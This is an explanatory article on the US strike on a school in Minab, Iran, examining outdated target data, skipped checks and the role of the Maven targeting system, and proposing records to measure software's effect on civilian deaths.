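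Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). People checked and approved targets, but officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had helped cut much of the staff work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

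On that first day, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's sources said 123 children died, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

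Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible for the school strike. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Four months later, the Pentagon had still not formally released its findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The best account of the cause therefore comes from officials speaking anonymously, most recently to Bloomberg in September 2026.

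The evidence is strongest for the role of outdated data. A preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to a New York Times passage quoted by FlowingData. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the military had not connected that tool to its official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

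There is also considerable evidence that people skipped or weakened the checks. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams, which map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site. Three sources told CNN that the platform staff used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to reverify old intelligence. They said decision-makers ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy.

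The role of AI is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final decision on what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

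The Bloomberg and CNN accounts suggest different failures. If staff assumed Maven would warn them about old data and it did not, they trusted the software too much. If it did warn them and they carried on, either they trusted it too little or their superiors cared more about speed. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or reached different people. Without the full inquiry, outsiders cannot tell which failure mattered more.

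Lawfare argues that the problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This is partly right, since the military could have bombed the school from the same database without any AI. Some of the military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. But software that cuts hours of work to minutes is part of the process, and it gives analysts fewer chances to look at a recent photograph and notice a playground.

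Political leaders also ordered an overwhelming assault, and officials told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time available to finalise targets. A more accurate weapon would not have helped, because the Tomahawk is already a guided missile, and guidance cannot protect civilians when staff have given it the coordinates of a school.

Minab shows how even a relatively easy check can fail when targeting moves fast. It is not evidence of how often armies misidentify people, because most of these targets were sites. A school is easier to verify than a person, who can move overnight or lend a phone to a relative. This school's wall, separate entrances and sports markings had been visible from above for years. At ten minutes per target, 21 analysts could have compared the first 1,000 targets with recent imagery in one working day. The US government chose when to start the war, so it could have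 allowed a day for this check.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found anomalies. Such checks could be very useful, particularly if they include analysts' notes that never reached the target database.

Software that judges images can make the same mistake as people, though. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models from eight developers in simulated targeting scenarios. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, many of the models regularly identified the Minab school as a military target from satellite images taken as recently as 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not Claude's competence in real military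 operations. That is a fair caution about applying the result to Maven, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model would have caught this error.

The legal findings do not depend on how much AI contributed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

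### Records that would allow a real comparison

To measure what software does to civilian deaths, researchers would need a record of every attack that includes:

- whether a person or a program first proposed the target
- what evidence staff checked and how long they spent on it
- the rules in force, including the ceiling on civilian deaths
- the weapon and the expected number of deaths
- who actually died

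They would also need the proposals that staff rejected, since software might save lives by leading an officer to call off an attack. A record of completed attacks alone would omit those cases.

An army could then compare units that received the software at different times. Suppose two units each carry out 100 attacks a month and kill three civilians per attack. Commanders then loosen the rules for both units, and one of them receives the software. The unit without software now makes 150 attacks a month and kills four civilians in each, or 600 in total. The unit with software makes 300 attacks and kills three in each, or 900 in total. Looser rules raised monthly deaths from 300 to 600, and the software added another 300 even though it lowered deaths per attack from four to three. A researcher who compared only the second unit's deaths before and after the change would wrongly attribute the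 whole increase to the software.

The two units would have to face similar fighting. If the army gives new software first to the units with the most dangerous missions, those units may kill more civilians simply because their missions are more dangerous. The army could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of several similar units gets the software first.

A few very deadly attacks can also distort an average. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025. If those strikes came just before or just after the military began using a new program, they could determine the result of a small study. Researchers would need data on many attacks, and should report both how often attacks killed civilians and how many civilians died.

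Airwars can often find out who died in a strike, but rarely whether software helped choose the target. The Pentagon knows much more about its software but keeps most of that secret. One exception came after strikes in Iraq in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

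In Somalia, the records are getting worse as the bombing increases. The United States had declared at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm from its operations, and it could require the same report to state whether software had proposed the target of each strike.
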